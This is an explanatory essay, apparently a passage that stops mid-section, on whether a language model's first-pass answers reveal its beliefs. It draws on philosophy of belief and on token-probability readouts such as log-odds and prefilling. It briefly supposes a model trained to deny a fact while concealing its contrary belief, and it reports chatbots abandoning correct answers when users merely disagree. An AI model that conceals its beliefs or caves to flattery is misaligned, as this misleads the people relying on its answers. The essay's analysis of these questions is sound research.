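# Do a language model's first answers reveal its beliefs? Methods for eliciting belief from language models

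## What it could mean for a language model to believe something

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. They answer factual questions in the same form a person would use to state a belief, such as "Yes, Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Malawi." Belief elicitation is the attempt to find out what belief, if any, such an answer reflects. The model may have had a settled tendency to treat the claim as true before anyone asked. It may have arrived at the claim while processing the question. Or the wording of the question may have led it to answer "yes" when another wording would have led it to answer "no".

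A model could answer "yes" to each of three questions for a different reason. It has probably stored the answer to "Is Lake Tanganyika deeper than Lake Malawi?", which is in any encyclopedia (Tanganyika is about twice as deep). It probably has to work out the answer to "Are there more than 40 primes below 200?" (there are 46). "Should voting be compulsory?" has no agreed answer, and the reply may well depend on framing, which means any feature of a question that should not affect its answer, such as its wording, the order of the options or the answer format. These explanations are guesses, because a bare "yes" looks the same in each case.

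Whether models have beliefs matters because some of the things people want to say about them presuppose beliefs. Calling an answer a lie, for example, implies that the speaker believed something the answer contradicts. A model that wrongly names Malawi as the deeper of two lakes has made a mistake that better training data might fix, unless it believes the other lake is deeper, in which case something else has gone wrong. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that much worry about AI safety also assumes systems with goals and a view of how to reach them. Bryan Wilder, writing about what he calls "LLM psychology", gives a more everyday reason. We predict other people by asking what they believe and want, and if those categories do not fit models, we need to know that this method will fail.

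### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each list at first carries information about its own token alone. The model then revises the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for "Malawi" comes to reflect that the question compares Malawi with Tanganyika. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The model's weights are the fixed numbers that govern this process, and its activations are the temporary numbers it computes for a particular prompt.

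The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, the software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If the model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, then at temperature T the probability of that token is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all candidates j. For example, if the only candidates are "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, "Yes" has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "Yes" every time. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so a model that answers "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday may not have changed, since sampling can pick different tokens from the same probabilities.

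A model can process only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the user's question, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and whatever the model has written so far. An instance is a model together with the text currently in its context window. When ten thousand people talk to the same chatbot at once, each is using a separate instance of the same weights.

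Developers set the weights in two main phases. In pretraining, they show the model huge amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. In the training that follows, people or other AI systems rate its responses, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining rewards plausible continuations and puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. The later phase adds other rewards, but raters can reward an answer for being agreeable as easily as for being right. A reply about compulsory voting could partly reflect what most authors wrote and partly what raters liked.

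Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is made of sampled tokens and goes into the context window, so the answer depends on it. To count primes, for example, a model can list 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, then count them. A first-pass answer is one the model gives before writing any reasoning. It still comes out of many layers of calculation, so the model may have worked it out rather than recalled it.

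### An answer is an event and a belief is a standing state

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, for example that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. People who believe this hardly ever think about it, so philosophers distinguish a standing (or dispositional) belief from an occurrent one, which is the belief at the moment it comes to mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry finds plaid ties hideous, although the thought rarely crosses his mind. He believes it even when he isn't thinking about it, just as "Corina runs a six-minute mile" is true even while Corina is asleep.

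A person's answer is a momentary event, and it can conflict with their lasting state of mind. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He argues that her judgement is genuine but her belief is "in-between", so it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. If a person's sincere statement can leave open whether they believe it, a single sentence from a chatbot does little to settle what the chatbot believes.

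A belief-like disposition is a stable tendency to answer, infer and act as if a proposition were true, across many ways of asking. It may or may not be belief in the full human sense. The disposition is a prior belief if the model had it before the question was asked, and a newly formed belief if it arises while the model reads the prompt, reasons or answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations. They also consider an objection drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence, but a chatbot's weights don't change during ordinary use. They reply that models learn within a conversation. For example, a model that is shown the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better when asked for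 Marie Curie's. But they acknowledge that if Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs and no standing ones, because its weights stop responding to evidence once training is over. Anyone who accepts her premises should therefore be wary of the phrase "prior belief" in its full sense. The thinner notion of a belief-like disposition still applies, since it requires only a stable tendency.

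### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief, and each of their accounts sends an experimenter to look in a different place.

On the dispositional account, believing something is just having the right pattern of tendencies. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, set out a version that covers experience and inference as well as outward behaviour. His later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this tends to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but extraversion consists in the outgoing pattern itself, so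 a creature with the same pattern and a very different internal makeup would be just as extraverted.

Feeling revolted is hard to attribute to a language model, since models may have no experiences at all. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. A model believes* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked about P directly, often relies on P where P is relevant to something else, rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, draws the obvious consequences, and continues to do all this unless it is given new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Its answer began with iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded with cobalt instead. He did not credit it with a belief* in either answer, but he thought such models plausibly did believe*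 that Paris is the capital of France. Models have changed a lot since then, so the verdict on cobalt may not hold for newer ones, but the conditions apply to any model. The conditions have no precise cutoffs, which Schwitzgebel regards as a merit because whether to ascribe a belief* depends on whether the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

Interpretationists also look at behaviour, but they start from the person trying to make sense of it. The two best-known holders of this view are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we predict what a system will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions look unrelated until we suppose that she believes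 a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief consists in showing a pattern of behaviour that this supposition captures. He accepted the awkward consequence that a good enough chess program has beliefs too.

This view attributes beliefs and desires together, because what Heddy does depends on both. So when Goldstein and Levinstein apply it to ChatGPT and similar models, they ask whether the models pursue any goals. Their best evidence that some do comes from coding agents, which are models that carry out long software tasks with access to files and tools. Such an agent breaks a goal into parts, runs tests and revises its plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and each session typically starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones.

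Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a language model's behaviour may be too unstable for it to have beliefs, since a slight change in the wording of a prompt may change the behaviour a great deal. They sketch two possible replies but leave the question open. Perhaps every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the instance playing chess today need not agree with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying answers, and the model's statements differ from its beliefs. This second reply needs some support beyond the inconsistencies it explains, because if every inconsistency can count as insincerity, no pattern of answers could ever show that a model lacks a belief. Wilder makes the general point that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour, so an interpreter needs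 a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, evidence and actions should fit together. Researchers have begun to test models against such standards in simple decision problems.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries a content, such as *garden snails are hermaphrodites*, and that the mind can use in reasoning and in deciding what to do. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are among the prominent defenders of this view. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate both requirements with Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the model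 uses it, because a powerful probe might reconstruct the board from a mere record of the moves. So the researchers edited the activations to change the board they appeared to encode, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

Even a representation that a system uses may fall short of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. The standard of correctness for belief is truth, and a false belief is defective as a belief. An internal state can represent Paris as the capital without being subject to that standard, as an act of imagining does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

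The three accounts usually agree, but they can disagree in unusual cases. Suppose developers train a model to deny that Tanganyika is the deeper lake, however anyone asks. When it plans a diving expedition, it still budgets more cable for Tanganyika, and an internal state that carries the correct comparison causes it to do so. A representationalist has good reason to say that the model believes Tanganyika is deeper. An interpretationist will probably agree, and also attribute to it a desire to conceal that belief, if this best predicts its behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's account, this is an in-between case, because half the pattern is missing.

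### Shanahan's caution and Chalmers's detour

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Readers took him to mean that a model is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). He is concerned with how we use the word "believes", and he ranks systems by how comfortably it fits them.

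The simplest case is the bare model, a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities. Shanahan is willing to say that it encodes knowledge, but thinks it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot, which runs the model in a loop that samples replies and takes turns with a user, at least has some behaviour, but he still wouldn't say it has beliefs in the full sense. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, and will then speak and act differently depending on what they find. For Shanahan, talk of belief originally applies to this kind of interaction with the world, which a simple chatbot can't have. Systems that see images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer to it.

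Models have gained some ways to check what they say against the world. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, a Google system that links a language model to a robotic arm and can pick out a bag of potato chips on request. But an experimenter who asks for a first-pass answer, with no search tool and no room to reason, takes most of these abilities away. Shanahan's caution therefore applies especially to first-pass answers, which researchers most often use to try to identify a model's beliefs.

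*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more permissive view, on which our habit of ascribing beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to think they have them, though other considerations could defeat it. It calls for much greater care about ascribing consciousness. Human belief is also an imperfect standard for comparison. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes an audience member objecting to a speaker's use of "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

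In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs", a term researchers can use without settling this argument. A system quasi-believes that p if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists treat this definition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of "quasi-belief", so someone who thinks models have no minds can accept that they have quasi-beliefs.

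The drawback is that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them, as Chalmers says in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025). Congdon thinks this standard is too low. He argues that a model's quasi-beliefs flip as soon as it is told to play a villain, and that a state one prompt can overturn is better described as a prediction about the current text. This is a fair objection to inferring a lasting belief from a single conversation, but it has less force against the claim that a model quasi-believes something for as long as the conversation lasts. The objection also explains why a belief-like disposition has to hold up across many ways of asking, a requirement that a Roomba's map can't meet.

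### Who would hold the belief

Congdon's villain raises a further difficulty. When someone says that "the model" believes Tanganyika is deeper, what is the believer?

The believer might be the trained weights. Every conversation with the model uses the same weights, and a prior belief that shows up in any fresh conversation must come from them. But Chalmers does not think we talk to the weights, and Congdon sets out his reasons. Weights are numbers, which compute nothing until a machine runs them. Chalmers rejects the machine too, because one machine serves many conversations and a single conversation can move between machines. He settles on the thread, a series of processing steps that each inherit the conversation so far. In the terms above, a thread is roughly an instance followed through time. If instances are the believers, two copies of one model can disagree without either contradicting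 itself. Goldstein and Levinstein considered this answer to the problem of instability.

The believer might instead be a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant or the villain that the model adopts because of its training or instructions. Wilder says we could see the model as a platform that simulates many agents with different beliefs, or as one agent with beliefs of its own beneath the characters. On the platform view, a disagreement between two personas is no more puzzling than one between two characters in a novel. If we see the model as a single agent, the disagreement may be a sign that the agent is incoherent or that it never existed.

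Experiments can help show whether a belief belongs to the weights, the instance or the persona. An answer that recurs in every new conversation and under every assigned role suggests a belief held by the weights. An answer that appears only after a certain exchange, and disappears when the user starts a new conversation, belongs to the instance. An answer that changes with the role belongs to the persona, and questions about compulsory voting are an obvious way to test for this. Whether an answer is a lie also depends on which of the three is meant. Suppose a user asks a model to play a dishonest geographer, and it says that Lake Malawi is deeper than Lake Tanganyika. The geographer has lied, but the instance has followed an instruction, and the same weights will very likely produce the answer "Tanganyika" in the next conversation.

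## Judgements that report an old belief and judgements that form a new one

A belief that belongs to a model's weights existed before the conversation began, but a belief that belongs to an instance may have formed only in response to the question. People can also be unsure whether they already held a belief or formed it when asked. Someone who tells a canvasser that voting should be compulsory may have thought so for years, or may have formed the opinion during the conversation. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) describes how a person might find out which it was, and how the attempt can fail. The method is close to what experimenters do when they ask a model for a first-pass answer.

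### Judging and believing

For Shah and Velleman, a judgement is a mental act of affirming a proposition, and a belief is a mental state of representing it as true. A student who works out from a map that Nairobi is south of the equator makes a judgement at that moment. Normally she continues to believe it afterwards. The judgement and the belief are both correct only if Nairobi is south of the equator.

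People also affirm things without judging them to be true. A detective may assume that the butler is lying to see where the assumption leads. Shah and Velleman count an affirmation as a judgement only if the person is trying to affirm what is true. They describe someone who adds up a long column of numbers, gets 1,234, and wants to check the sum before believing it. She would use 1,234 if she had to act at once, but for now she treats it as a hypothesis, and there is nothing wrong with holding a false hypothesis while testing it. A belief must also respond to evidence. It tends to form when there is evidence for it and fade when there is evidence against it, although wishful thinking can interfere.

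It is hard to say what would count as a language model trying to affirm only what is true, because it can write the same sentence, such as "Lake Malawi is deeper", in a quiz answer and in a story. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) draws on David Hume's theory of belief to suggest how the two cases might differ. Two systems could agree on every probability inside a hypothetical scenario, yet only one might go on to use the conclusions in its ordinary planning. This is a reason to credit only that system with believing them.

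### Two readings of one question

"Do I believe that p?", where p is any claim, can mean "Did I already believe p before I considered the question?" or "Do I believe p now, as I answer?" Shah and Velleman compare it to a canvasser's question, "Do you intend to vote in the next election?" If she wants to know your intention as you answer, you can decide on the spot and truthfully say yes. But that decision can't justify a yes if she wants to know what you intended before she rang the bell.

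On either reading, you can try to answer by asking yourself whether p is true. To find out what you already believed about the two lakes, you put the question to yourself as a "brute stimulus" and see what you are inclined to say, without reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the state of mind you are trying to detect. To find out what you believe now, you can reason as much as you like before reaching a judgement about the lakes, and you will normally believe what you have judged.

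Shah and Velleman admit that both procedures can fail. Your first thought may misrepresent what you already believed, as when someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks of Sydney first. With reasoning, a nervous flyer may conclude that his plane will not crash but still believe that it will. They regard only the flyer as irrational, because he tried to settle his belief by reasoning and a phobia settled it instead, whereas the misleading first thought involved no reasoning.

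### When asking creates the belief

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the world, not about your own mind. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. If you try to follow the rule, you will almost always be right about what you believe, even if you are wrong about p. For example, if you mistake a neighbour's sprinkler for rain and conclude that you believe it is raining, you do believe it.

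Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, objects that the rule may create the belief it reports. Suppose someone asks whether you believe it is raining, and you have no belief either way. You look outside, see rain and say that you do. Your answer is true, but only because you looked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You will find that they are, but you won't learn whether they were wiggling before you tried.

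Gertler's remedy is to use only the evidence you already have. She imagines a diner facing a mirrored wall. A companion asks the diner whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. If the diner turns round, she will find out who it is, but she will no longer be able to answer her companion's question. Gertler concludes that people have to look inward after all to learn what they already believe.

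This precaution does not always help. Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. As an adult he knows this is nonsense and says so when asked, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and has to drop a few grains over his shoulder. He could discover the old belief by imagining a spill and noticing his dread, but considering the evidence about salt will never reveal it. In another of Gertler's cases, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. She happens to be worried about money when someone asks about their future, so she thinks of his poor prospects as a pianist and says she doubts they will marry. Gertler bases this case loosely on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who found that people explaining their feelings cite reasons that are easy to recall and put into words, and often change their attitudes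 to fit those reasons. So thinking it over may lead Lucy to an answer that doesn't reflect her long-held belief, and her belief may then change to match that answer.

Byrne gives his best reply in his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011). He denies ever having proposed that people can learn what they believed earlier by examining the evidence later. He says that your mind is often already made up, and that you conclude you believe Obama was born in Hawaii by recalling that he was. Byrne left Gertler's detailed objections aside for lack of space, but his point answers part of her worry, because recalling a fact need not create a belief. It doesn't help people tell whether they recalled the answer or just arrived at it, since Byrne's rule yields "I believe it" in both cases.

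For the same reason, an experimenter gains little by asking a model "Do you believe that Tanganyika is deeper?" instead of "Is Tanganyika deeper?" If Byrne is right, even a person answers the first question by answering the second. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* goes further and argues that judging that p and attributing the belief to yourself can be a single mental act. In a review of Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, Peterson (2018) doubts that people typically reason in Byrne's way, since a fact about the world is usually poor evidence that anyone believes it. But that is no reason to think that a model has a better method.

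### Judgement without belief

The nervous flyer is a disputable example. Cassam (2011) suggests in *Knowing What You Believe* that the flyer may only fear that the plane will crash, or be unable to get the thought out of his head. Cassam prefers a case from Christopher Peacocke that doesn't involve a phobia. An academic judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign undergraduate degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions and recommendations show that she does not believe it. Cassam treats her judgement as some evidence of what she believes, but he thinks her conduct outweighs it, because she would act this way only if she doubted that the foreign degrees were as good.

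Some philosophers would still say that she believes what she sincerely says, because they give speech and conscious judgement priority over other behaviour. Marley-Payne opposes this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing and not believing. An experimenter does not need to settle this dispute, because on any of these views her statement is a poor guide to whom she will hire.

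Philosophers also disagree about how judging is related to believing when all goes well. In an earlier paper, *Judging, Believing and Thinking*, Cassam wrote that judging that p "normally leads one to believe that p". Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, quotes this as an example of the view that judgements cause beliefs. He finds the view odd because it implies that someone who has just made up her mind does not yet believe her conclusion. He proposes that judging can be coming to believe, much as a boss fires someone by saying "You're fired". But Jenkins accepts that judging something you already believe forms no new belief. A person who judges that Tanganyika is deeper may therefore be acquiring a belief or only expressing one.

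Models retain conclusions differently from people. A model's weights stay fixed, so a conclusion lasts only as long as the text or activity it produced remains available. During that time, the conclusion can look more settled than it is, because a model that has written "Foreign degrees are just as good" may simply repeat that sentence when the user asks again. Peacocke's example suggests a better check, which is to give the model job applications to rank and see whether the country of the degree makes a difference.

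### Using the stimulus test on a model

An experimenter would put the lake question to a model as a brute stimulus by asking for the answer at once, with no written reasoning, search tool or reference text. This also comes close to Gertler's rule about using only the evidence you already have. But the prompt has to contain at least the question, which can itself hint at an answer if it is worded as "Isn't Tanganyika deeper?" rather than "Which lake is deeper?" The experimenter also can't stop the model from reasoning in its layers without visible text, so its first answer may go beyond what it has stored.

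A person who asks herself a question may find that nothing comes to mind, but a model that has to choose between "yes" and "no" will produce one of them whether or not it has a view. The experimenter can add "I don't know" as an option, but then the result also depends on how readily the model has learned in training to give that answer.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Asking Lucy about Schroeder may change her mind permanently, so nobody can ask her again as if for the first time. An experimenter can ask a model the same question in a thousand new conversations, each starting from the same weights. If the model forms its answer anew each time, the experimenter can at least see how much the answer varies.

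### Four origins of an answer

A model may retrieve an answer it stored during training, derive a new one from other stored information when it answers, or take one from the prompt. It may also answer without having any existing view, in which case the wording of the question or random sampling determines the answer.

Of the three recurring questions, the one about lakes probably calls for retrieval and the one about primes for derivation. A model might remember that there are 25 primes below 100, count another 21 between 100 and 200, and get 46. But some mathematical texts list these totals, so the model could have stored the answer instead.

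"Should voting be compulsory?" is harder to classify. If the user has just mentioned being proud of Australia's compulsory voting, the model may base its answer on that remark. With no such hint, it may have no standing view and give whichever answer the question's wording suggests. Its developers may also have trained it to give balanced replies to political questions. It would then be retrieving a habit of replying, which could be very stable without being a view about voting.

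Whether a judgement reports an old belief or forms a new one depends on the prompt as well as the subject. If a user pastes in a false report that Lake Malawi is 2,000 metres deep and asks which lake is deeper, the model may rely on the report, on what it remembers, or on both. A correct answer that comes from a pasted report shows only that the model can use the report. Wu makes a related point with two imaginary systems that have to learn a hidden setting from one example and then use it to classify inputs. If an experimenter writes the correct setting into their memory, both classify perfectly. When they have to learn it from the example, one still classifies perfectly and the other is right only half the time, even though both report identical probabilities. How well a system performs when given the setting therefore does not show whether it could have learned it.

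A model that answers wrongly may still have stored the relevant information. Wu cites experiments in which Berglund and colleagues trained models on facts that linked names to descriptions. The models often failed when the question was reversed, though they did better when the prompt included the fact. They may have stored the information in a form that the reversed question did not reach. A hint might help them reach it but can also give the answer away.

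### Is a readiness to derive an answer already a belief?

Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but Gertler points out that it is still natural to say they believe there are none. They would agree at once that there are none, using only what they already know about the moon and the people who have been there. Gertler calls this an implicit dispositional belief, without insisting that it is a belief in the full sense. It differs from a mere disposition to believe. If it is raining, someone sitting near a window is disposed to believe that it is, because she would only have to look. Until she looks, she doesn't believe it, even implicitly.

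The case for counting a readiness to derive an answer as a belief is strongest if beliefs are patterns of behaviour. Someone who would say at once that there are no bicycles on the moon, and would reject a plan to go and collect them, behaves just like someone who has stored that sentence. It would be strange if the two differed in belief only because one had already thought about the matter. If a model reliably answers that there are more than 40 primes below 200, and uses this correctly elsewhere, it may not matter whether it recalls the number or computes it in its layers.

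However, this generous view is hard to limit. A schoolchild who knows how to test for primes can work out that there are 46 below 200, but she does not believe it before she has counted them. If she did, we would all believe a vast number of theorems that nobody has yet thought of. Representationalists can also object that believing something requires an internal state with that content, which the child lacks until she finishes counting. Gertler notes that even if the child uses only her own knowledge, seeing that a claim follows from what she accepts may itself count as new evidence. Gertler suspects that the difference between implicit beliefs and dispositions to believe is a matter of degree.

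For models, it makes sense to draw that line by how much help the model needs to answer. If a model gives the right answer on a first pass, however the question is phrased, it had a belief-like disposition before it was asked, even if it derives the answer each time. If it reaches the right answer only by writing out the primes, it already had the means to form the belief, but the belief is new. A model that succeeds on the first pass half the time falls between the two. Determining how the model computes its answer would require evidence from inside the model.

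### What each origin predicts

The four origins should produce different results when an experimenter rewords the question, gives the model room to reason or shows it new evidence.

| Origin | Rewording the question | Room to reason | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from training | The answer stays the same, unless the new wording fails to trigger recall | The answer rarely changes | Good evidence moves the answer; a bare denial should barely move it |
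| Derived on the spot | Easy answers stay the same; hard ones vary, with errors that need not follow the wording | Answers become more accurate and agree more often | Pointing out a faulty step changes the answer; a bare denial should not |
| Taken from the prompt | The answer stays the same while the relevant passage remains, and may change when it goes | The model may check the passage against what it has stored | A rival passage can easily reverse the answer |
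| No standing view | The answer follows the wording or the order of options, or varies at random | Different runs may reach different conclusions | Whatever the model read last may have a large effect |

No single column identifies an answer's origin. An answer can survive rewording because the model has stored it, because the model can derive it easily, or because every version of the question contains the same hint. Removing the hint would expose the third possibility. To separate the first two, an experimenter could ask a question on the same subject that requires a harder calculation, such as how many primes there are below 2,317, which few texts would state. Accuracy should fall more sharply if the model relies on a stored total than if it derives its answers.

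When a model changes its answer after reasoning, it may have corrected a slip, as the person who thought of Sydney would. But Lucy also changed her answer after thinking, and her new answer was a worse guide to what she had believed. A model that writes out an argument about compulsory voting may likewise favour whichever considerations are easiest to put into words. Its reasoned answer may be the better one to act on, but that does not show the model held it all along.

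### What a changed answer shows

The last column of the table rests on the assumption that a model treats a user's objection as evidence. Experiments have found that chatbots sometimes abandon correct answers when a user merely disagrees. Wu works out when this would show that they never believed those answers, using the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, which takes up Hume's idea that belief is steady. On this theory, you believe A if and only if P(A | E) > r for every E that has nonzero probability and that you do not already believe to be false. Here P(A | E) is the probability you give A supposing E is true, and r is a threshold of at least one half. So a claim you believe stays probable whatever you suppose, as long as the supposition fits with everything else you believe.

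Suppose a model gives a probability of 84% to Tanganyika being deeper and the user accepting the answer "Tanganyika", and 10% to Tanganyika being deeper and the user objecting. It gives 2% to Malawi being deeper and the user accepting the answer, and 4% to Malawi being deeper and the user objecting. Suppose also that it believes Tanganyika is deeper but has no belief about whether the user will object. If the user objects, only the two cases with an objection remain, and the probability that Tanganyika is deeper falls from 94% to 10/14, or about 71%. The model should now be less confident that Tanganyika is deeper, but it cannot believe that Malawi is, because that would require a probability above one half.

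The general argument has the same form. If the objection is consistent with everything the model believes, and the model updates by the ordinary rules of probability, its new probability for A is P(A | E), which is still above one half. So if the model now sincerely asserts the opposite, at least one assumption must be false. Its first or second answer may not express a belief, the model may not update in this way, or the objection may have contradicted something else it believed, such as that no user would dispute the point. In that last case, Leitgeb's condition does not guarantee that the first belief will survive. The argument does allow the model to say that it is no longer sure.

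Wu therefore concludes that it is unsafe to infer a settled belief from a first answer, but that a reversal doesn't show that the model had no belief, or even that changing its answer was irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed conditions for belief don't settle what a reversal shows either, because they require beliefs to fit together at one time and leave stability over time to later work. According to Wu, when an answer changes, the model may have computed a new response, taken on a different role in the conversation, or changed an internal commitment. The words "Sorry, you're right, Malawi is deeper" are compatible with all three. If the model then budgets more cable for a dive in Tanganyika than for one in Malawi, it has probably changed its role in the conversation and kept its old view of the lakes.

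## Reading a belief from the words and probabilities a model gives

An experimenter testing whether rewording a question changes a model's answer first has to establish what the answer was. A model asked whether Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Malawi may write "Yes", or "Both are very deep, but Tanganyika more so", or a paragraph that gives no definite answer. Whatever it writes, it also assigns probabilities to all the tokens it could have written instead. A readout is a procedure that turns a model's output or internal activity into a measured answer. Five common readouts need only the text and the token probabilities, and they can give different results for the same model and question.

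### The first token

The cheapest readout needs one run of the model and no generated text. The experimenter supplies the question, adds an instruction such as "Answer Yes or No", and reads the probability of each answer as the next token. Models treat "Yes" and "yes" as separate tokens, so the experimenter adds up the probabilities of all the spellings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, reduce the comparison to a single number, the log-odds of Yes against No:

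δ = ln Σ P(y | x) − ln Σ P(n | x)

Here x is the prompt, y runs over the accepted spellings of Yes, and n runs over those of No. When δ is zero, the two answers are equally probable. The probability of Yes, given that the answer is either Yes or No, is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)).

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.20 and "no" 0.04, with 0.40 spread over everything else. Yes totals 0.36 and No totals 0.24. The normalized probability of Yes is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60, and the log-odds are ln(0.36 / 0.24), or about 0.41. Ignoring the lower-case spellings gives the same 0.60 in this example. But if "no" had 0.16, Yes and No would each total 0.36, and an experimenter who counted only the capitalized spellings would still report 0.60 for Yes.

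The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.40, which belongs to tokens such as "Both" or "I" that open longer replies. If all those replies went on to say that Tanganyika is deeper, the model would answer yes 76% of the time. If they all said the opposite, it would do so 36% of the time. If they were all refusals, 0.60 would describe only the cases in which the model answers. Totals of 0.0006 for Yes and 0.0004 for No would also give 0.60, although the model would be almost certain to write something else. Experimenters should therefore report the combined probability of Yes and No next to the ratio.

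Researchers differ in how they handle the probability a model gives to words other than the answer options. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides P(True) by P(True) + P(False) and drops any case where neither word is among the most probable tokens. This avoids treating tiny probabilities as answers, but it may also remove the questions where a model is most inclined to qualify its answer. An audit in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) added up the probabilities of the variants of "A" and "B" in eight recent models. The two letters had most of the probability in seven of them, but a lot went to other tokens in Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest.

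Even a valid first token can be misread. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the readout records as choosing option A. Their solution, called prefilling, is to write the start of the model's reply for it, for example "The correct option is:", and read the token that follows. Over 14 sets of questions, prefilling raised the average accuracy of eight open models by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, went from 34% to 72% on a test of academic knowledge with no change to its weights, so its low score was largely due to how its answers were measured. When the subject is compulsory voting, however, prefilling pushes the model to take a side it might otherwise have declined to take.

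When the format of a model's answer is unrestricted, its first token may reveal only a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems. When the researchers made the model start with a much less likely token, it got the right answer almost as often.

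### The whole completion

An experimenter can instead score complete answers by appending each candidate to the prompt and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "Tanganyika" splits into two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36. The formula for δ still applies, but each P(y | x) is now the probability of a whole phrasing.

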